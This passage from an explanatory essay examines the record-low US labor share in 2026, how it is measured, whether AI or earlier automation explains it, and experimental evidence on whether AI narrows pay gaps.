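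Barr also cited the labor share, which fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Between the Second World War and the early 2000s, the share was mostly between 60 and 65 percent.

*U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains how the bureau calculates the labor share. Statisticians divide the total that businesses outside farming pay their workers by the value those businesses add, both in current dollars. Value added is roughly a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies. If a bakery sells $500,000 of bread, spends $200,000 on flour, power and other supplies, and pays its staff $180,000, its labor share is 60 percent. The remaining 40 percent includes profit, interest and the cost of replacing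 worn-out ovens.

This measure leaves out government and farms, though news reports often call it the workers' share of GDP. It is also an estimate, which the bureau first published as 52.9 percent for the quarter and later revised. Estimating it is difficult partly because a self-employed shop owner's income combines pay for her work with profit from her shop, and statisticians have to decide how to divide the two. Barr said measurement problems explain some of the decline since the early 2000s, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

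The decline is large. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). To bring it back to that level, employers would have to pay workers about 21 percent more in total for the same output. Over 26 years, however, the decline means that pay grew only about 0.7 percent a year more slowly than the value of what businesses produced.

Most of the years in which US workers' share of GDP declined came before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main cause of the whole decline. Sunil (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, names automation, globalization and weaker unions as causes. Industrial robots and ordinary software replaced workers long before today's AI, and companies moved factories to countries with lower wages.

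AI may have more to do with the latest drop. The share fell by 0.9 percentage points in one quarter, more than twice its average annual decline since 2000. Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, or 9 percent, in the same quarter. Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) attributed the new low to a productivity boom in which output was growing faster than wages. But productivity growth picked up before most companies had adopted AI, and one quarter's profits can be unusually high for many reasons.

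AI could also lower the labor share without displacing anyone. A chip design company with enormous profits and a small staff has a very low labor share, so the national share falls as such companies grow, even if every other company pays its workers as before. A record low labor share is therefore not evidence for Cook's warning about jobs.

The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, describes another way this could happen. Data centers use vast amounts of capital but employ very few people once they are running. He argues that spending on them is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing, which would have employed many more workers. Demand for labor then grows more slowly, and so do wages.

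Krugman expects AI to harm workers through their pay rather than through mass unemployment, and he thinks real wages might even fall. The figures for late 2026 fit his view better than they fit a wave of displacement, since unemployment was low and prices were rising faster than wages.

### Evidence that AI can narrow pay gaps

The best evidence that AI could narrow income gaps comes from experiments in which it helped the weakest performers most. Barr described one by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in his July speech. College-educated professionals wrote short reports or analyses, then did a second round with AI. On average, AI cut the time they needed by 40 percent and improved quality by 18 percent. People who had done worst without AI improved the most, so the gap between the best and worst narrowed.

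If that carried over to ordinary jobs, a new employee could do nearly as well as a veteran, and their pay might converge. People with a good idea but no training in accounting or programming could also start a business more easily. Barr thought the gains could be largest for less skilled and less educated workers.

But the experiment measured performance, not pay. If weaker writers catch up with the best ones, their employer might raise the weaker writers' salaries or stop paying the best ones a premium. Either would make pay more equal, but in the second case the owners would keep the savings. The employer might also need fewer writers, and a comparison of the people still at work would leave out those who lost their jobs. In the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employers seemed to have cut back on hiring young people without changing starting salaries.

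Everyone in the experiment had a college education and received the same AI tool. Access is much less equal outside the experiment. In a Fed survey that Barr cited, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less. A tool that helps the least skilled workers most can still widen the gap between them and other workers if they rarely use it.

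Barr also suggested that AI could reduce inequality by creating better-paid jobs. He gave a weak example, an estimate that 12 million Americans make a full-time living as social media influencers. That would be about 7 percent of the labor force, and the estimate comes from a LinkedIn post. His better example was spreadsheets, which took over the simplest parts of accounting and made accountants more productive. Spreadsheets show that software can make the people who keep their jobs more valuable, but the example is less informative about the bookkeepers whose work was mostly those simple parts.
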